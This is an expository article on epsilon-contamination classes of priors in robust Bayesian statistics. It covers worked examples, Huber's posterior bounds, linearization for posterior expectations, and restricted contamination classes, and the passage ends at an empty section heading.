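# Epsilon-Contamination: Robust Bayesian Reasoning with a Possibly Corrupted Prior

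## Priors, posteriors and the contamination model

In Bayesian statistics, an epsilon-contamination model is a set of prior distributions that replaces a single prior the analyst only partly trusts. Each distribution in the set is a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the prior the analyst wrote down and weight ε to some other, unknown distribution. The analyst can use the set to work out how far a conclusion could move if part of the prior were wrong. Statisticians first used the formula in the 1960s for faulty measurements and applied it to priors in the following two decades.

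### Bayes' rule in a small case

A prior distribution gives the probability of each hypothesis before an observation. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, gives the example of a physician who thinks a patient has a 1 percent chance of having a disease. A test for the disease is positive for 95 percent of people who have it and 10 percent of people who don't. These two figures are the likelihood of a positive result, which is its probability under each hypothesis.

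The test is positive. There are two ways in which this could have happened. The patient is ill and the test detected it, with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or the patient is healthy and the test gave a false alarm, with probability 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. The sum, 0.1085, is the marginal likelihood, written m(x|π): the probability that the prior π gave to the data x before anyone saw them. Bayes' rule divides the part that belongs to a hypothesis by this sum. In general form,

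π(θ|x) = f(x|θ) π(θ) / m(x|π),

where θ is the hypothesis and f(x|θ) the likelihood. For the disease the result is 0.0095 / 0.1085, or about 8.8 percent. This is the posterior probability. When θ can take a continuum of values, an integral replaces the sum and nothing else changes.

A Bayesian acts on a posterior by assigning each possible outcome a numerical utility and choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Statisticians usually work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. Suppose the loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient, 20 for leaving a sick one untreated, and 0 for the other outcomes. Before the test, treating has an expected loss of 0.99 and waiting has one of 0.20, so the physician waits. After the positive result, the expected losses are about 0.91 and 1.75, so the physician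 treats. Treating has the lower expected loss when the probability of disease is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

All of this depends on the 1 percent prior. A colleague who started with a prior of 0.5 percent would reach a posterior of 4.6 percent after the same result and would not intervene.

### Why one exact prior is hard to defend

Few physicians could explain why their figure was 1 percent and not half of that. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime code-breaker at Bletchley Park, built a view of probability on this difficulty. People can judge that X is more likely than Y, but such comparisons only confine a probability to an interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes the picture usually attached to Good's name, a "black box" with exact probabilities inside, whose owner sees only the comparisons that come out. Good's writings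 leave it unclear whether he believed in the exact numbers or used them as a device for calculation, but he thought it was often convenient to work with an exact estimate. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further, holding that a person may know her own mind perfectly well and still decline to name a number because the evidence does not warrant one.

There is a practical difficulty too. An expert can supply a handful of facts about a prior, and many distributions will fit them. Ruggeri repeats an example that the statistician James Berger published in 1985. An expert judges that an unknown quantity θ has median 0 and quartiles −1 and 1, and that its distribution is symmetric with a single peak. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits. So does a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off far more slowly. One measurement x of θ then arrives, with normal error of variance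 1, and the two priors lead to these posterior means:

| Measurement x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.09 | 6.87 |
| Cauchy prior | 0 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 4.09 | 9.80 |

For measurements up to 2, the choice between the normal and Cauchy priors matters little. For a measurement of 10, the normal prior gives an estimate more than three units below the measurement, while the Cauchy prior gives one only a fifth of a unit below. The expert's judgements provide no reason to prefer either prior.

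Asking the expert more questions would narrow the gap but would take more effort. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, found that usable tools were still fairly far off and that efficient methods were lacking. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, pointed out that an analyst choosing variables for a model can face far too many candidate models to elicit a subjective prior for each. He added that a large effort is rarely worthwhile during model building, since the analyst may discard the model the next day.

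An analyst who can't specify an exact prior can work with a class of priors. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Good with this idea and Berger with reviving it in 1984, in a long essay that laid the foundation of what Berger called the robust Bayesian viewpoint. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's standard from a later paper, that an answer to a statistical problem is good only if it is close to the Bayesian answer for any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data.

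The analyst chooses a set of priors, Γ, and finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest across the set, which bound the posterior range. Doubt about the prior makes little difference to the question at hand if this range is narrow. If it is wide, Ruggeri advises shrinking the set by further elicitation or collecting new data. If neither is possible, the analyst has to act on the range as it stands, for example by using a rule that guards against the worst prior in the set.

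A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents the agent's beliefs.

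Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two views of how reasonable the priors in a set must be. For a robust Bayesian, each prior should be one that a person could reasonably hold, given what is known. In the theory of upper and lower probability, only the class as a whole has to be reasonable, especially at its extremes. The calculations are much the same under both views. However, the widest contamination class contains some very strange priors, and whether they count against it depends on which view one accepts.

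### From contaminated data to a contaminated prior

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution but include some gross errors, such as a slipped decimal point. He wrote the distribution of a measurement's error as

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε a known fraction and H the unknown distribution of the gross errors. An ordinary average can do very badly here. If 5 percent of the readings come from a normal distribution with ten times the usual spread, the variance of a reading rises from 1 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and the average needs about six times as many readings to be equally precise. Huber's remedy lies between the mean and the median. The mean minimises the sum of the squared deviations. Huber's estimator squares only the deviations below a threshold and lets the penalty for larger ones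 grow in a straight line, so that a single wild reading has a limited pull. The threshold depends on ε: with ε = 0 the estimator is the mean, and as ε approaches 1 it becomes the median.

Put a prior in the place of the error distribution and the same formula expresses doubt about the prior. Huber himself took this step in 1973, when he bounded posterior probabilities under arbitrary contamination. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, made a fuller study of the class

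Γ = {π : π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq, q ∈ Q}.

Here π0 is the base prior that the analyst elicited. The contaminating fraction ε is the amount of error in π0 that the analyst considers possible. The contamination q is an unknown distribution from a collection Q. Berger and Berliner let Q contain all distributions in one version and only symmetric ones with a single peak in another.

One can think of the true hypothesis as drawn from π0 with probability 1 − ε and from q with probability ε, where the analyst knows only that q belongs to Q. Γ reduces to the single prior π0 when ε = 0. It contains every distribution when ε = 1 and q is unrestricted, which amounts to having no prior opinion. A positive ε limits how much of π0 could be mistaken, but it does not imply that π0 is mistaken if q may equal π0, because Γ then includes π0.

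The contamination models for data and for priors have similar formulas but describe different faults. In the data model, ε is the rate of bad measurements, so with ε = 0.05, about fifty of every thousand readings are bad. A contaminated prior is a single distribution over hypotheses, set before the first reading, and later readings add no contamination to it. Either fault can occur without the other. In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) allow for both in a regression model that learns weights on randomly generated features, using ε for the prior and η for the likelihood. They suggest that an analyst who knows the subject can set η to an upper bound on the expected fraction of corrupted or outlying observations, and ε to the amount of prior misspecification the analyst will tolerate.

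Most of the literature on Bayesian robustness deals with the prior alone. Pericchi explains that errors in the model of the data typically matter more, but statisticians have better tools for them in model selection and hypothesis testing, and the prior is, or at least looks like, the weakest part of the analysis. Ruggeri adds that computations are easier for priors and that classes of likelihoods are hard to interpret. These reasons are partly about convenience, and a narrow posterior range over Γ does not protect against a wrong likelihood.

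### The bounds before any data

Take an event A, meaning any set of hypotheses. Each member of the class gives it the probability

π(A) = (1 − ε)π0(A) + εq(A).

Only q(A) can vary. If q may be any distribution, q(A) ranges from 0, when all of q's mass lies outside A, to 1, when all of it lies inside. So the lower probability of A is (1 − ε)π0(A) and the upper probability is (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε. For π0(A) = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28.

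The formulas hold for events that are neither impossible nor certain. An impossible event, meaning one that contains no hypothesis, has probability 0 under every q, and a certain event has probability 1. If π0 gives probability 0 to an event that could be true, the event's upper probability is ε, so contamination can give positive probability to a possibility that the base prior excluded.

The interval always has width ε, but π0(A) is seldom at its midpoint. In the example, it extends 0.02 below the base value and 0.08 above. The imbalance is severe for rare events. With ε = 0.1, the physician's 1 percent becomes an interval from 0.9 to 10.9 percent. Treatment was worthwhile above 4.8 percent, so even before the test, the best action depends on which prior in the class is used, although the priors all share nine tenths of their probability.

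Ruggeri compares the contamination class with the set of all distributions within a total variation distance ε of π0, meaning those that change no event's probability by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, an event with base probability 0.01 can rise to 0.11 in that set, about as far as under contamination, but it can also drop to 0. Contamination can add a good deal of probability to an event but can remove only a fraction ε of what π0 gave it. The contamination class is therefore of little use to an analyst who suspects that π0 greatly overstates the probability of some hypothesis, unless ε is large.

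Caprio and colleagues note that the lower probabilities also determine the class completely. If a distribution π gives every event at least (1 − ε) times its probability under π0, then π − (1 − ε)π0 is nowhere negative and has total mass ε. Dividing it by ε yields a probability distribution q, so π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq belongs to Γ. The class is also convex, because an average of two contaminations is another contamination. To make it closed, Caprio and colleagues admit distributions that are only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities must add up over finitely many disjoint events but not necessarily over infinitely many.

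### Where the error in a prior comes from

In imprecise elicitation, an expert's opinion may be sound but the record of it is rough, as when a normal curve stands in for a median and two quartiles. In honest misspecification, the record may be faithful, but the opinion, or the convenient mathematical form chosen for it, is wrong about the world. For example, a physician may sincerely believe that 1 percent of patients are ill while working in a clinic where 5 percent are. In corruption, somebody who profits from a wrong conclusion has planted part of the belief, or a flawed training process has left it in the agent. An adversary would look for the hypothesis where an error does the most damage, whereas a rounding error would fall there only by chance.

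The statisticians who developed the class in the 1980s and 1990s were mainly concerned with elicitation. Berger and Berliner call π0 the elicited prior, and Sivaganesan describes ε as the amount of elicitation "error" or the uncertainty in π0. Caprio and colleagues are concerned with misspecification, particularly Gaussian priors that are tractable but rarely exact. They illustrate the worst case by saying that the ε share may be "placed adversarially", but their setting does not involve anyone tampering with the prior.

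Ruggeri cites contamination by all possible distributions as an example of a class that is easy to compute with but useless. The class includes priors that put all of the contaminating mass ε on a single point, and hardly any expert holds such an opinion. It is too broad to describe elicitation error, so statisticians restricted the shape of q. The objection is much weaker when an adversary may have corrupted the prior, because an adversary could plausibly plant a spike on one well-chosen hypothesis.

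Corruption also changes which prior the agent can inspect. In the classical setting, the agent knows π0 but is unsure how it may be wrong. An agent whose beliefs are already corrupt can inspect only the mixture p, the prior it now holds, and not the clean prior g it would otherwise have had.

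## Bounding a posterior when the contamination can be anything

Before any data arrive, a contamination class with unrestricted q gives every event an interval of width ε. After that, the width also depends on the data. With ε = 0.1, a positive test widens the physician's interval for the disease from 10 percentage points to 46, while a negative test narrows it to less than one. The base prior and ε are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the likelihoods.

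### The posterior as a weighted average

Take one member of the class, π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq. Its marginal likelihood is an average of two others:

m(x|π) = (1 − ε)m(x|π0) + εm(x|q).

To get the posterior, multiply π(θ) by the likelihood f(x|θ) and divide by this sum. The product f(x|θ)π0(θ) equals m(x|π0)π0(θ|x), which is Bayes' rule for π0 rearranged, and the same holds for q. So

π(θ|x) = (1 − λ)π0(θ|x) + λq(θ|x), where

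λ = εm(x|q) / [(1 − ε)m(x|π0) + εm(x|q)].

The posterior of the contaminated prior is a weighted average of the base posterior and the contamination's own posterior. The contamination's share was ε before the data and is λ afterwards. The relation between the two is simplest in terms of odds:

λ/(1 − λ) = [ε/(1 − ε)] × [m(x|q) / m(x|π0)].

q's share grows if the data are more probable under q than under π0, and shrinks if they are less probable. If one thinks of the true hypothesis as drawn from either π0 or q, λ is the posterior probability that it came from q.

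The change can be very large. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, simulated samples of twenty readings with normal error of variance 1. Their base prior for the unknown mean was normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and one contamination they tried was normal with mean 3 and variance 1. The ratio m(x|q)/m(x|π0) was 0.029 for a sample averaging 0.26 and 261 for a sample averaging 4.09. With an ε of 0.1, the contamination's posterior weight λ would be 0.3 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second.

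### Huber's bounds

In practice the analyst doesn't know q and has to find the worst one. Huber solved this problem for posterior probabilities in *The Use of Choquet Capacities in Statistics* (1973).

Let C be a set of hypotheses, such as an interval of values of θ, and let P0(C|x) be its posterior probability under the base prior. Write a for (1 − ε)m(x|π0), which does not involve q. Split the contamination's marginal likelihood into a part u that comes from hypotheses inside C and a part v that comes from hypotheses outside, so that m(x|q) = u + v. The posterior probability of C is then

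P(C|x) = [aP0(C|x) + εu] / [a + εu + εv].

Raising v increases only the denominator, so it lowers the probability of C. Raising u adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator of a fraction no greater than 1, which raises it. The smallest value therefore needs u to be zero and v to be as large as possible. These two aims don't compete, because putting all of q's mass outside C serves both. With the mass there, v is the average likelihood of the hypotheses that q covers. An average can't exceed the largest of the values in it, and it reaches that value only if all the mass sits where the likelihood is greatest. So the lower bound is

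(1 − ε)m(x|π0)P0(C|x) / [(1 − ε)m(x|π0) + ε sup f(x|θ) outside C],

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest. For the upper bound, all of q's mass goes to the most likely point inside C:

[(1 − ε)m(x|π0)P0(C|x) + ε sup f(x|θ) inside C] / [(1 − ε)m(x|π0) + ε sup f(x|θ) inside C].

An analyst who has already computed the base posterior needs little more than two maximisations of the likelihood to get both bounds.

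For the physician, C is the single hypothesis that the patient is ill. After a positive test, the largest likelihood inside C is 0.95 and the largest outside is 0.10. The marginal likelihood under the base prior was 0.1085, of which 0.0095 came from illness. The lower bound is 0.00855 / (0.09765 + 0.01), or 7.9 percent, and the upper bound is (0.00855 + 0.095) / (0.09765 + 0.095), or 53.8 percent. This range is very wide, but all of it is above the 4.8 percent at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Before the test, the better decision depended on which prior in the class the physician used, but after a positive result treatment is better under all of them. After a negative test, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.7 percent, and waiting is better under every prior. So an analyst can't judge from the width of a posterior range alone whether doubt about the prior matters.

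### Why the extremes are point masses

When θ is continuous, the contaminations that attain Huber's bounds put all of ε on a single value. Spreading the mass would include values with a lower likelihood and bring the average likelihood down. This spike makes the unrestricted class very unlike an expert's opinion, but it also makes the calculation easy, because a search over all distributions reduces to a search over single points. Discrete priors still give the extremes under some restrictions on q. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, found this when they fixed the probability that q gives to each of several intervals.

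The location of the worst spike depends on the data and on the question. A different measurement moves the point of highest likelihood, and a different set C changes which points are available. So usually no single prior in the class attains the bound for every observation, and someone who had to plant a false belief before seeing the data could not expect to do as much damage as the bounds allow. The bounds are still correct for the data in hand, because some prior in the class attains each bound or comes arbitrarily close to it.

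A continuous π0 gives probability zero to every exact value of θ, and no amount of data changes that. Under contamination, the upper bound for a single value θ1 is

εf(x|θ1) / [(1 − ε)m(x|π0) + εf(x|θ1)],

which can be close to 1 if π0 gave the data a very low probability.

### A normal example

Sivaganesan uses a standard example in which one measurement X of θ has normal error with variance 1. The base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and ε = 0.1. Given X = x, the base posterior is normal with mean 2x/3 and variance 2/3. The central interval C that holds 95 percent of this posterior extends 1.60 on either side of 2x/3.

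Suppose first that x = 1. The interval is (−0.93, 2.27). Under the base prior, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, so m(x|π0) is the density of that distribution at 1, which is 0.195. The most likely point outside C is its upper end, 2.27, where the likelihood is 0.179. The lower bound is

(0.9 × 0.195 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 0.179) = 0.86.

Within C, the likelihood is highest at θ = 1, the measurement itself, where it equals 0.399. Adding 0.0399 to the numerator and denominator of the base value gives an upper bound of 0.96. The posterior probability of C, nominally 95 percent, could therefore be anywhere from 86 to 96 percent.

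At x = 3, the interval is (0.40, 3.60) and the range runs from 0.55 to 0.97. The base prior, ε and the nominal 95 percent haven't changed. The same calculation for other measurements gives:

| Measurement x | Chance under π0 of a value at least this far from 0 | Largest λ from a spike outside C | Range of P(C given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
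| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.26 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.07 to 1.00 |

The range widens as the measurement becomes more surprising under the base prior, for two reasons. First, m(x|π0) falls from 0.195 at x = 1 to 0.051 at x = 3, so the base prior's term in the formula shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Second, the base prior pulls the interval C towards zero, away from the measurement. At x = 3 the upper end of C is only 0.6 above the measurement, and the likelihood just outside C has risen to 0.333. The first effect alone would reduce the lower bound to 0.69, and the two together reduce it to 0.55. At x = 5 the measurement itself lies outside C, and a spike there leaves C with hardly any posterior probability.

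Nearly all of the movement is downwards. The upper bound can't exceed 1, and the base value is already 0.95.

Pericchi describes this as a general feature of classes built around a base prior, which become more imprecise when the data and the prior conflict. This seems sensible, because a measurement that π0 made improbable is some evidence that π0 was wrong, and an analyst who allowed for that beforehand should be less sure of conclusions that rest on π0. It is harder to accept that this happens so soon. Under the base prior, a measurement at least 3 away from zero comes up about one time in twelve, which few people would take as a sign of a faulty prior. The lower bound is as low as 0.55 because the class contains a prior with a tenth of its mass at exactly 3.60. If the contaminated prior must keep a single peak at zero, Sivaganesan's lower bound for the same measurement is 0.86.

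Al-Labadi and Evans measured the effect by the largest possible value of m(x|q)/m(x|π0), which is the highest likelihood of any hypothesis divided by m(x|π0). This ratio is never below 1, because m(x|π0) is an average of likelihoods. For the two samples of twenty readings described earlier, it was 4.7 and 2,097. In another example, they estimated the success rate of a yes-or-no trial using a prior with mean 0.2. Three successes in twenty gave a ratio of 1.4, while seventeen in twenty gave about 46,000. They conclude that analysts should check whether the data conflict with the prior before reporting any inference. The check doesn't require choosing ε. However, the ratio also rises as the likelihood gets sharper, so it grows with the sample size even when the data agree perfectly with the prior.

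### Intervals that lose least to contamination

Once the data are in, the analyst can still choose C. Many intervals have a posterior probability of 95 percent under the base prior, and their lower bounds differ only through the largest likelihood outside the interval. To keep the lower bound as high as possible, the analyst should choose a C that leaves out only hypotheses with low likelihoods.

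A likelihood region does this. It consists of all hypotheses whose likelihood is at least some cut-off k, so no hypothesis outside it has a likelihood above k. No other set with the same base posterior probability can do better. Suppose the largest likelihood outside another such set were k′, lower than k. That set would have to contain every hypothesis with a likelihood above k′, which means the whole likelihood region plus the hypotheses whose likelihoods lie between k′ and k. If π0 gives those additional hypotheses any probability, the set has a higher base posterior probability than the likelihood region, which contradicts the assumption that the two probabilities are equal.

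Wasserman (1989), in *A Robust Bayesian Interpretation of Likelihood Regions*, showed that the posterior probability of likelihood regions is relatively insensitive to contamination of the prior. Statisticians who don't use priors build confidence intervals from the same regions, and this result gives a Bayesian justification for doing so. Al-Labadi and Evans generalised it to cases where only one feature of θ is of interest. They proved that, among sets with the same posterior probability of one half or more under the base prior, the region chosen in this way has the narrowest range of posterior probabilities as the contamination varies.

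In the normal example, a likelihood region is an interval centred on the measurement. At x = 3, the region with 95 percent base posterior probability is (0.66, 5.34). The likelihood at its ends is only 0.026, compared with 0.333 at the upper end of the central interval, and the lower bound rises from 0.55 to 0.90. The upper bound is still 0.97, because both intervals contain the measurement. However, the likelihood region is less precise about θ, at 4.7 units long compared with 3.2 for the central interval. At x = 1, where the base prior and the measurement agree better, the likelihood region is (−0.73, 2.73). It is only a quarter of a unit longer than the central interval and also has a lower bound of 0.90.

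The likelihood region loses the least, but it can still lose a lot. For x = 10, its lower bound is below 2 percent. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Relative Belief Inferences*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Al Labadi and Evans (2017) concluded that conflict between prior and data affects all Bayesian inferences. An analyst can't avoid the problem by choosing another region with the same base probability, because that region would be at least as sensitive.

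### Bounds on posterior expectations

Often the quantity of interest is a posterior mean or an expected loss. Let ψ(θ) be the quantity whose expectation the analyst wants, and let E0 be its posterior expectation under π0. With a again standing for (1 − ε)m(x|π0), a contaminated prior gives

E(ψ|x) = [aE0 + ε∫ψ(θ)f(x|θ)q(dθ)] / [a + ε∫f(x|θ)q(dθ)].

The contamination q appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Each is linear in q, so averaging two contaminations averages the corresponding values. The ratio is awkward to maximise directly because it is not linear in q.

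The solution is to guess an answer and test it. Pick a trial value t and ask whether any prior in the class gives an expectation above t. Multiplying through by the denominator, which is positive, turns the question into whether some q makes

a(E0 − t) + ε∫(ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ)q(dθ)

greater than zero. This expression is linear in q apart from a constant, so its largest value again comes from putting all the mass on one point, wherever (ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ) is greatest. The upper bound is therefore the value of t that solves

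(1 − ε)m(x|π0)(E0 − t) + ε sup (ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ) = 0.

The left side falls steadily as t rises, so the equation has only one solution, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For the lower bound, the smallest value of (ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ) replaces the largest. If ψ equals 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, the equation reduces to Huber's formula.

Lavine used this kind of test in 1987 for priors whose densities lie between two given limits. Lavine, Wasserman and Robert Wolpert later developed it into a general technique called linearization. It applies to any class of priors over which one can maximise a linear expression, and the contamination class is one of the easiest cases.

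The factor (ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ) depends on both the value of ψ(θ) and the likelihood. A hypothesis with a large ψ(θ) may raise the expectation only slightly because its low likelihood leaves it with little posterior probability. Lavine compares the calculation to balancing a seesaw with its pivot at t, where each hypothesis is a mass at position ψ(θ) whose weight is its posterior probability. Moving a little prior mass further out gives it more leverage but may also make it lighter.

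In Lavine's example, the unknown θ is the chance of success in each of two trials. The prior gives probability 0.8 to θ = 0.1, and 0.1 each to θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.9. If the first trial fails, the predicted chance that the second succeeds is 12.9 percent. Moving the prior mass at 0.8 up to 0.9 lowers this prediction to 12.2 percent, even though it moves mass to a higher chance of success. A failure is half as likely under θ = 0.9 as under θ = 0.8, so the moved mass counts for less after the first trial, and θ = 0.1 gets a larger share of the posterior.

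The normal example contains the same compromise. At x = 3 the base posterior mean is 2, and solving the equation gives a range of 1.88 to 2.69 for the posterior mean. A spike at 3.86 attains the upper bound. Spikes further out would have more leverage, but their likelihoods are too low. The range extends much further towards the measurement than away from it, because a spike gains weight only near the measurement. At x = 1, where the base posterior mean is 0.67, the range is 0.58 to 0.83, less than a third as wide.

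These ranges are finite because a normal likelihood falls off much faster than θ grows. If (ψ(θ) − t)f(x|θ) is unbounded above, so is the posterior expectation, however small ε is. The posterior variance requires an extra step because it involves the square of the mean and so is not a single ratio of this kind. *Range of posterior measures for priors with arbitrary contaminations* (1988) treats both the mean and the variance, for normal and Poisson likelihoods.

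### When the same calculation works for other classes

Huber pushed u and v to their extremes separately and then found a single q that attained both. For other classes of priors, the first step always works, but the second may fail. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, determined when the second step succeeds.

For any prior π, the posterior probability of C is U/(U + V), where U is the integral of the likelihood with respect to π over C and V is the same integral outside C. The fraction rises with U and falls with V. So across a whole class of priors, no posterior probability of C can exceed

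largest U / (largest U + smallest V).

This bound holds for every class, but it may be too high, because the prior with the largest U need not be the one with the smallest V. Suppose three hypotheses have likelihoods 1, 1 and 0.2, and the class consists of the priors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) and all their weighted averages. For the first hypothesis, the largest U is 0.5, from the first prior, and the smallest V is 0.12, from the second. The formula gives 0.5/0.62, or 0.81. The two priors give posterior probabilities of 0.50 and 0.77, and their averages give values in between, so the true maximum is 0.77.

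Wasserman and Kadane's condition concerns the upper probability of the class, written P̄. They assume that the class is compact, which roughly means that it includes the limits of its own members, and that it contains every distribution whose probabilities never exceed P̄. The bound is then exact if and only if P̄ is 2-alternating, meaning that for all events A and B

P̄(A ∪ B) ≤ P̄(A) + P̄(B) − P̄(A ∩ B).

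For a single probability distribution, the two sides are always equal. The contamination class also satisfies the inequality. Its upper probability is (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε for any event A that contains at least one hypothesis, and zero for the empty event. The π0 terms are equal on both sides, so only the ε terms can differ. If two events overlap, the ε terms contribute ε on the left and ε + ε − ε = ε on the right. If two nonempty events have no hypothesis in common, the ε terms contribute ε on the left and 2ε on the right, so the inequality is strict.

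When the condition holds, the upper probabilities alone are enough to compute the bound. The largest U is a Choquet integral, which integrates over t the upper probability that a quantity exceeds t. Here the quantity is the likelihood inside C and zero outside. In the contamination class, this upper probability is (1 − ε) times the base probability plus ε until t reaches the largest likelihood inside C, and zero after that. The integral is therefore (1 − ε)m(x|π0)P0(C|x) + ε sup_{θ∈C} f(x|θ), the numerator of Huber's upper bound. Similarly, the smallest V is (1 − ε)m(x|π0)(1 − P0(C|x)), and adding it to the numerator gives the denominator.

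Wasserman also applied this approach to belief functions, which distribute probability over sets of hypotheses rather than over single hypotheses, as an ordinary prior does. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) recounts his finding that upper and lower expectations of the likelihood, restricted to the set in question, give the posterior bounds directly. The contamination class is a simple case, corresponding to a belief function that spreads 1 − ε over single hypotheses according to π0 and assigns the remaining ε to the set of all hypotheses, without dividing it among them.

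*A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to uncertain likelihoods. It also proves that a 2-alternating upper probability stays 2-alternating after an update. An analyst can therefore apply the theorem again to the next observation, starting from the updated upper probability.

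## Limiting the shapes the contamination may take

At x = 3 in the normal example, the lower bound of 0.55 depended on a spike that no expert would put in a prior. Statisticians therefore looked for smaller collections Q that leave out the spikes and keep the priors a person might have. Ruggeri notes, however, that the most meaningful collections tend to be the hardest to compute with.

### Symmetric contamination with a single peak

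The simplest restriction requires q to be symmetric about the base prior's peak and to decrease on both sides. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) gives the ranges of the posterior mean, variance and probability of a set under this restriction, and under a looser one that requires q to have a single peak but not to be symmetric.

The calculation stays easy because any symmetric density with one peak is a stack of rectangles centred on the peak, which makes it an average of uniform distributions from −c to c (taking the peak to be at zero). The test for posterior bounds maximises an expression that is linear in q, and a linear expression is never larger for an average than for the best of its components. So the worst q is a single uniform distribution, and the analyst only has to search over c.

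A uniform distribution lowers the probability of the central interval C far less than a spike does, because it has to spread its mass over everything between the peak at zero and the region where it could lower that probability, and over the same range on the other side of zero. At x = 3, the worst uniform distribution extends from about −5.2 to 5.2 and lowers the probability of C from 0.95 to 0.91.

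Ruggeri reproduces figures by Shyamalkumar for a normal base prior of variance 1, with ε = 0.1. For a measurement x = 2, the base posterior mean is 1. The posterior mean can range from 0.93 to 1.45 under arbitrary contamination and from 0.97 to 1.12 under symmetric contamination. At x = 6, the range is about 2.6 to 8.5 under arbitrary contamination and about 2.9 to 5.9 under symmetric contamination. Requiring symmetry removes the priors that push the estimate past the measurement, but the range is still wide when the measurement strongly conflicts with the base prior.

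### Keeping a single peak in the whole prior

Symmetry is a strong assumption, since an analyst may well suspect that the base prior is wrong in one direction. Berger and Berliner therefore also studied a looser condition that lets q have any shape as long as the complete prior (1 − ε)π0 + εq still has a single peak in the same place as π0. The contamination can then be lopsided or lie entirely on one side of the peak.

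Sivaganesan worked out the form of the extreme priors in this class. The density may fall or stay level moving away from the peak, but it may not rise. Putting as much mass as possible far out on the slope therefore requires filling in the slope to a constant height, which makes a shelf. The shelf starts at some point s, at height (1 − ε)π0(s), and extends until the added mass equals ε. Outside the shelf, the prior is (1 − ε)π0.

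The prior that gives an interval C its highest posterior probability has one flat section, inside C. The prior that gives the lowest has at most two, on opposite sides of C and often overlapping its ends. If the likelihood is much smaller on one side, the section on that side disappears. Searching over all single-peaked priors therefore reduces to searching over one number for the upper bound on C's posterior probability and three for the lower bound. Sivaganesan also caps the prior's height at its peak to keep the contamination from concentrating there.

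Sivaganesan's published ranges for the posterior probability of the central interval C in the normal example are 0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3, but these ranges are too narrow. A counterexample is the prior that equals 0.9π0 everywhere except between 2.48 and 4.97, where it is constant at 0.0546. This prior never increases away from zero and its added mass is 0.1, so it belongs to the class. At x = 3, integrating the likelihood against it gives 0.0554 over C and 0.0702 over all θ. The posterior probability of C is therefore 0.79, well below the published minimum of 0.861. Part of the error may come from a formula in the article that divides the base prior's term by ε but not the contamination's term, which gives the contamination a tenth of its proper weight.

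Recalculated, the ranges for the three classes are:

| Contamination allowed | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any q | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Whole prior keeps its single peak at zero | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| q symmetric with a single peak at zero | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

At x = 3, requiring a single peak removes a little over half of the drop from 0.95. A surprising measurement still widens the range, which is several times wider at x = 3 than at x = 1.

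Another of Sivaganesan's examples, adapted from Berger, concerns a child's intelligence test. The child's true ability θ has a normal prior with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the test score has a normal error with standard deviation 10. With ε = 0.1, Sivaganesan requires a single peak at 100 and a median of 100. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 100 is then between 0.89 and 0.91 for a score of 115, and between 0.98 and 0.99 for a score of 125. Recalculation gives the same figures, provided the contamination doesn't raise the prior's peak.

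With arbitrary contamination the ranges would be 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.96 to 0.99, with most of the difference at the lower end. An unrestricted q can put its whole tenth of the prior just below 100, the most likely value for a below-average child who scores 115. A fixed median keeps half of the prior on each side of 100, so no mass can move from one side to the other, and the single peak limits how much can collect near 100.

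### Fixed quantiles and an ε that varies

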